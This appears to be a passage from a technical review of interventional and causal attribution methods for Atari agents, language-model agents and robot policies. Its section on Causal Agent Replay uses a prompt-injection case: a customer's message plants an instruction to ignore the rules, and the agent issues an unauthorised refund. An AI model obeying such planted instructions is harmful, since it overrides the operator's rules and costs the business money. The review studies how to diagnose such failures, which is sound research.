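The earlier objection to deleting pixels also applies to blurring. A half-smeared ball never appears in *Pong*, so the network may react to the blur merely because it is unfamiliar. Huber and colleagues found an extreme case in which some agents gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real one. Atrey and colleagues call such changes *distortions* because they alter the pixels but not the game's state. If the experimenter instead moves the ball inside the game, the game draws a sharp ball in the new place, and the network receives an image like those it was trained on.

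Intervening on the game can change several things at once. Moving the player's figure in *Amidar* also changes its distance from every enemy, so the experimenter cannot tell which change mattered. Atrey and colleagues call this a *fat-hand* intervention, after a hand too large to move one thing without knocking others. In chess, removing the white queen leaves a playable position, but it also greatly weakens White and changes which moves are legal. Because the legal moves change, SARFA compares only those that are legal both before and after the removal.

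Atari agents commonly receive the last four frames together so that they can judge speed. If the experimenter moves the ball in only the newest frame, the ball appears to jump across the screen, which would never happen in the game. To avoid this, the experimenter can change the game's state a few frames earlier and let the game draw all four frames.

Blurring parts of a picture estimates which parts the network used to compute its scores for that picture. Changing the game itself tests what the agent would do in a different situation, which is what a claim such as "it aims at tunnels" is about.

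### Maps with a behavioural test attached

Later work has paired maps with experiments in response to this objection. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object, tracked the totals through training, and then tested the agent's behaviour. They mainly used relevance propagation and repeated the Atari analysis with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method. They computed the maps for the network's last hidden layer rather than for the scores of the moves. Because that layer is continuous, the gradient methods did not have to differentiate through a discretising step.

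In *Breakout*, two kinds of agent that learn Q-values ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for two kinds that learn a policy directly. All four saliency methods showed the Q-value agents' heavy reliance on bricks, although SmoothGrad also exaggerated the bricks' share for the policy agents. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the Q-value agents lost nearly all their reward, while the policy agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall or the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

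Recoloured bricks also never appear in the normal game. The collapse confirms that the first pair of agents depended on the bricks' pixels, but it doesn't show whether they used the bricks to plan their shots or were merely disrupted by an unfamiliar colour.

A version of *Pong* with two balls gives a cleaner test, because it records what the agent does in the game. Beylier and colleagues set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Some agents had trained with a second ball that earned no reward. That ball still had some saliency in their maps, and they sometimes played it.

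The four methods' maps differed more in their details. In this *Pong*, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps each put over 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put much less there. The hidden layer is another limitation. In the agents that learn a policy, it feeds both the choice of move and the estimate of how the game is going, so a map of that layer mixes the two quantities that Huber and colleagues had separated.

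Most methods for ranking the inputs behind a single decision use saliency maps, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of 238 papers that deal directly with explaining agents, only 55 include tests of their explanations on people. Counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the state that would make the agent choose differently, are less common. They treat the move itself as the output, so they avoid the gap between scores and choices. However, they require a search for a change to the state that changes the move, and this search gets harder as the number of things in the game that could change grows.

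## Agents and robots re-run to a success or a failure

In longer tasks, people usually care less about a single action than about an outcome many steps later, such as a customer-service agent refunding an order it shouldn't have or a robot arm dropping a cup. The outcome is often just yes or no, so it jumps between two values instead of changing smoothly. The path from a decision to its outcome also runs through web servers, databases or the physical world, which provide no derivatives, so the computation graph is broken there. Re-running the system avoids both of these obstacles to gradient methods, provided that the experimenter can restore the situation and let the system continue from there.

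This is harder than pressing the Atari joystick because these systems often behave randomly. A language model that samples its words may issue a refund on one run and refuse on the next, even if nothing has changed. A single re-run that ends differently therefore proves little, and the experimenter has to compare how often each ending occurs.

### Redrawing one decision

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) does this for agents built on language models. In the main example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call does the damage, but the agent made the decision a step earlier. Asking another language model to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure works badly. On one benchmark Shah cites,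 the best such judge picked the right step about 14% of the time.

Shah describes the run as a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one follows from the earlier ones. Each step passes its results on to the next:

$$s_k \;\to\; a_k \;\to\; o_k \;\to\; s_{k+1}$$

The state $s_k$ contains everything the agent uses to decide at step $k$, including its instructions and the full message history. The agent takes action $a_k$, and a tool returns the result $o_k$. After the last step, the whole run receives an outcome score between 0 and 1. The model draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. After an intervention on one part of this chain, the agent makes all later decisions again. Shah defines five interventions.

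| Intervention | Change at step $k$ | Question in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draw the action again from the same model | Would the agent usually decide to refund? |
| Action | Force a chosen action | What if it had refused? |
| Observation | Replace a tool's result | What if the lookup had found no order? |
| Context | Edit the message history | What if the planted instruction were missing? |
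| Policy | Let another model take over | Would a different model have refunded? |

The software estimates the effect of step $k$ by resampling. It keeps every earlier step as it was, then redraws step $k$ and runs forward $K$ times. The share of runs that end badly estimates the probability of failure when step $k$ is redrawn. The effect of the step is the observed outcome, which was bad, minus this share. Shah reports a confidence interval with each effect.

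These effects can't simply be ranked by size, because redrawing a step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose the agent would decide to refund in 40% of runs, and always calls the refund tool once it has decided. Redrawing the decision lowers the share of bad outcomes from 100% to 40%, an effect of 0.6. Redrawing the harmless lookup before it has the same effect, because the agent then makes its decision again. Redrawing the tool call has no effect. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, here the decision, and calls it the *point of commitment*. The choice can depend on the number of runs, because a late step with a small effect may fail this test with 20 runs and pass it with 200.

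Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one three-step model, the middle step alone determined the outcome, and the rule identified it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. A redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, so the chance of a bad outcome is 0.09 with both steps redrawn, 0.3 with one held at its original action, and 1 with both held. In either order, holding the first step adds 0.21 to that chance and holding the second adds 0.70, so each step's exact Shapley value is the average, 0.455. Shah's estimates from random orders were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The estimates added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

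Resampling one step at a time assigns too much credit in this model. Redrawing the first step, which also redraws the second, has an effect of 0.91, and redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70, for a total of 1.61. The commitment rule identifies only the second step, although the failure needed both.

The calculations work on the artificial models, but Shah did not test the method on a set of real agent failures with known causes. Resampling can also miss a cause, a problem that does not show up in these models. If the agent obeys the planted instruction every time, redrawing any step changes nothing, so no step gets any credit. Deleting the instruction from the message would then expose the cause, but the experimenter has to think to try it.

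*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with corrections that a language model writes, and counts the step as responsible if any of three corrections turns the failure into a success. This can find a mistake that the agent always makes. But it can also identify a later step as responsible when a good correction there only makes up for an earlier mistake. Three attempts also make a chance success more likely. If each corrected run had a one-in-five chance of counting as a success for reasons unrelated to the correction, at least one of the three would succeed 49% of the time.

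They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but confirmed only the 201 repairs to computer programs by running the corrected version. For mathematics, web search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Those results depend on the model's predictions being right, and re-running is supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

### One robot input during one phase

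*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies re-running to a simulated robot arm. The arm's controlling program, or *policy*, is OpenVLA-OFT, which receives a picture of the scene, a picture from a wrist camera, readings of the arm's own position (*proprioception*) and a written instruction. Kim and Park wanted to know which of these inputs the robot needs and when. An instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" might matter only until the arm has reached for the right object.

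Kim and Park start with one successful run and divide it into three to six phases at points where the robot's actions change sharply. The policy chooses eight actions each time it reads its inputs, so the inputs can change only once every eight actions. Kim and Park therefore move each phase boundary to the nearest point where the inputs can change. A *block* is one input during one phase, so a run with four inputs and five phases has 20 blocks.

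They then restart the task from the same initial state and replace the inputs in some of the blocks. An average image replaces a camera picture, average readings replace the proprioception, and an empty text replaces the instruction. If $S$ is the set of blocks left intact, the value of that set is the probability of success,

$$V(S) = E[Y], \qquad Y \in \{0,1\}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the robot completes the task. The Shapley formula from the column function then divides the success among the blocks. Instead of testing all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 blocks, Kim and Park sample 128 random orders and restore the blocks one at a time in each, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. By the same formula, their 30 tasks need about 78,000 runs for each kind of replacement.

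In 25 of the 30 tasks, the input with the highest score changed at least once from one phase to the next. On tasks where the instruction names the goal, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and proprioception gained importance later. Some of the changes may be noise, because in artificial games with known answers, 128 orders gave an average error of just under 0.03, which is enough to swap two inputs with similar scores. Also, in 55 of the 92 changes, at least one input led in both phases, tied with others in at least one of them.

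### Why stored observations answer another question

After each intervention, the simulator produces new pictures and readings from the arm's current position. If a missing wrist picture makes the arm stop two centimetres to the left of a bowl, the next picture shows it there. The policy may then correct the error, or it may close the gripper and miss the bowl.

An experimenter could avoid the simulator by feeding the policy the pictures stored from the original run, altering one of them and measuring the change in the next action. This would measure an input's effect only in a situation that the original run reached, and it couldn't determine whether the robot would have succeeded. The later stored pictures would still show the arm above the bowl, so errors could not build up and the policy would have nothing to correct.

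In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy without proprioception on LIBERO, the benchmark of simulated tasks that Kim and Park also used. On recorded demonstrations, its errors were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, so the missing input seemed to matter little. But when each policy controlled the arm, the full policy succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the group of tasks, while the policy without proprioception succeeded in 2% to 44%.

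They then took runs where the reduced policy had failed and restarted the simulator from moments saved just before the grasp. The full policy completed 94.4% of these restarts, and the reduced policy 5.6%. The situations were therefore still recoverable, and the reduced policy failed because it lacked the missing input. Each policy had only 36 restarts, but that is enough to establish a gap this wide.

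Kim and Park used new runs to compare several ways of ranking blocks. In the deletion test, they replaced the top one to five blocks and measured how much success was lost. In the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. In both tests, a higher score means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
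| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Removal of one block, with a re-run | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the change in the next action was much better than chance, but clearly worse than Shapley values from complete re-runs. Removing one block at a time needs far fewer combinations than Shapley values and did about as well on deletion, but it did badly on insertion, where a few blocks have to work together. No method did well on insertion in absolute terms, probably because a robot with five of its 20 blocks rarely completes a task.

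Re-running also showed that later inputs can make up for the loss of earlier ones. Among pairs of blocks that seemed to overlap, replacing the earlier block raised the later one's contribution from 0.025 to 0.082. Kim and Park had picked those pairs because their first estimates suggested this effect, so some rise was bound to appear. In fresh runs on 38 of the strongest pairs, the effect persisted, averaging 0.066. The robot often succeeded without returning to its original path. In the overlapping pairs, its average distance from that path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres, so comparing paths alone would have missed the recovery.

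### How many runs a difference needs

A yes or no carries little information, so re-running takes many repetitions. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, the share of successes in $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two conditions, the squared errors add up. With $p$ near 0.5 and 20 runs for each condition,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{20} + \frac{0.25}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

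A drop in success from 50% to 40% is smaller than this error. A difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

| Runs per condition | Standard error of the difference | Difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Testing 20 blocks one at a time for effects of 0.1 would take 8,400 runs, including 400 with every block intact. With 20 tests at the 5% level, there is also a 64% chance that at least one useless block will appear to matter, unless the experimenter tightens the threshold.

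Robot researchers commonly use far fewer runs than this. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each task ten times and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task. A survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), cites a worked example in which one policy beats another by 18 points over 20 runs each, yet the chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better is still more than one in ten.

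Pairing runs can reduce the noise. Kim and Park give every run within an order of blocks the same random seed, so some of the random variation cancels when they subtract neighbouring outcomes. If paired outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for 20 pairs would fall from 0.16 to 0.11. But the benefit shrinks as the runs diverge, and Shah notes that sharing randomness is hard once two language-model runs contain different text. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that small random differences over which application to open first led to entirely different runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that early differences grow as tasks get longer.

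Experimenters can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if they use a test designed for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such tests needed up to 70% fewer robot runs than fixed-size comparisons. Scoring partial progress also separated policies faster than recording only success, which gives a robot that grasps the cup and drops it the same score as one that never finds it. The count of restored cell types in the fly model also did not show partial progress. But partial scores change what is being measured, since an input may help the robot reach the cup without making it more likely to finish the task.

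### A smooth model that learned the wrong slopes

A researcher can train a neural network to predict the environment, then differentiate the network instead of re-running the environment. This *learned dynamics model* predicts the next readings from the current readings and an action, and it supplies derivatives where the real environment has none. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, tested this approach on simulated robots that walk, run or reach for a target. They added up to 100 irrelevant readings to the 5 to 24 real ones and asked which readings the robot's actions affect.

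The gradient method ranked each reading by the average size of its derivative with respect to the action. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of the correct readings it found, was between 0.44 and 0.50 out of a possible 1, and roughly half of its selections were irrelevant. On a reaching task, a robot trained only on those selections earned a reward of 5, compared with 929 when it was trained on the readings the interventional method chose.

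That method, *interventional boundary discovery*, collects 80 runs with a structured pattern of actions and 80 runs in which every action is random. For each reading, it measures the typical change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether it differs between the two groups. A reading that the actions can't affect should behave the same way in both groups. The procedure takes 32,000 simulated steps in total, and its F1 averaged 0.95 across 12 settings.

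The learned network is smooth and gave many irrelevant readings large slopes, so flat derivatives did not cause the gradient method's failure. Liu and colleagues blame *confounding*, which occurs when a hidden factor influences two things and makes one appear to cause the other. Suppose a hidden signal $C$ with a variance of 1 affects both the action, $a = C + \text{noise}$, and an irrelevant reading, $d = C + \text{noise}$. If the noise in the action has a variance of 0.25, the best prediction of $d$ from $a$ has a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8. A well-trained network learns that slope, which is correct for predicting $d$. But forcing the action to a new value changes neither $C$ nor $d$, so the action's true effect on $d$ is zero.

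Choosing the actions at random makes $a$ independent of $C$. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding 12 readings driven by a hidden signal and then letting the same signal influence the actions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three tasks.

| Method | Signal affects only the readings | Signal affects readings and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional boundary discovery | 0.949 | 0.949 |
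| Statistical dependence on the action | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Gradient of the learned model | 0.559 | 0.457 |

Confounding ruined the simple dependence measure and lowered the gradient score by about 0.1. But confounding can't fully explain the gradient method's low score, because it was only 0.559 before the hidden signal reached the actions. The network may also have learned false slopes from chance patterns in its training data, or the ranking may have favoured readings that vary on a larger scale.

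Replacing the derivative with a finite change would not fix the learned model. In the example, changing the action by a whole unit inside the network would still change the predicted reading by 0.8. Either the intervention has to happen in the real environment, or the network has to learn from data with randomised actions.

Interventions can also miss real effects if the experimenter measures the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues' standard test measures how much a reading changes from step to step. They added six readings whose average level responded to the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not, and the test detected at most 7% of them. When they also compared average levels, they detected them all.

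### Worlds that do not reset

A simulator can return to a saved state thousands of times, but real actions can be hard to undo, like issuing a refund, or impossible to undo, like breaking a cup. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses mock tools that return prepared results. Mock tools make the test safe, but after an intervention the agent may call a tool that it never called in the original run. Somebody then has to invent a result, because the recording doesn't contain one for that call.

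Agents that use commercial models have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A model can give different answers to the same text even with random sampling turned off, because the arithmetic varies with how many requests the server handles together. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A local model with a fixed seed reproduced them exactly.

Some robot tests avoid resets. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. If a robot knocks over a box in its second job, this may affect all 18 remaining jobs. Five runs of 20 jobs don't provide 100 independent results, so the benchmark's documentation recommends treating the run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between jobs. With so few independent units, an experimenter may detect only very large effects.

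The choice of replacement also matters for robots. Kim and Park repeated their attribution with grey pictures, blurred pictures and random noise as replacements. The rank correlations between the four sets of results ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the three most important blocks mostly stayed the same. The agreement was better than in the fly model, but the earlier objection to unnatural inputs still applies to all four replacements.

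A success flag also does not record why a run succeeded. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the inputs of several robot policies and found that the successes left after removing vision were largely coincidental. If an arm makes the same sweeping movement every time, it may push an object into the right place without using the picture. Such a run still counts as a success, so vision gets a lower score than it would if the flag measured whether the robot acted on what it saw.

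### Gradients as a shortlist

Gradient scores could still save computation by suggesting which steps to re-run. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) use small open models to rank the steps before an agent's action, without access to the model that acted. They describe the observed action and an alternative, take the difference between the logits for choosing each, and differentiate it with respect to the text of the earlier steps. They then give more weight to text that resembles the auditor's question, such as which policy allowed a cancellation.

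This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that remove parts of the text. It ranked the correct source step among the top five in 81% to 87% of cases, depending on the small model. The removal methods did so in 56% to 68% of cases, except the weakest, which fell to 49% with one model. However, the removal methods had no access to the auditor's question. The correct answers came from annotations that people had checked, not from re-running the agents, and the paper states that its aim is different from finding causes inside the acting model.

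If re-runs confirmed these rankings, testing only the top five steps instead of all 40 would cut the number of runs from 16,000 to 2,000, at 400 runs per step. But the shortlist would leave out the step that mattered in 13% to 19% of cases, and more runs on the five shortlisted steps would not reveal the mistake. Using some of the runs to test randomly chosen steps outside the shortlist would give some idea of how often this happens.

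Ranking inputs by how much they change the next action did far better than chance on deletion, which suggests that a shortlist could help with robots as well. Such a shortlist would be least reliable for inputs whose effects appear only several phases later. An experimenter should also measure the top-ranked blocks with fresh runs, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large.
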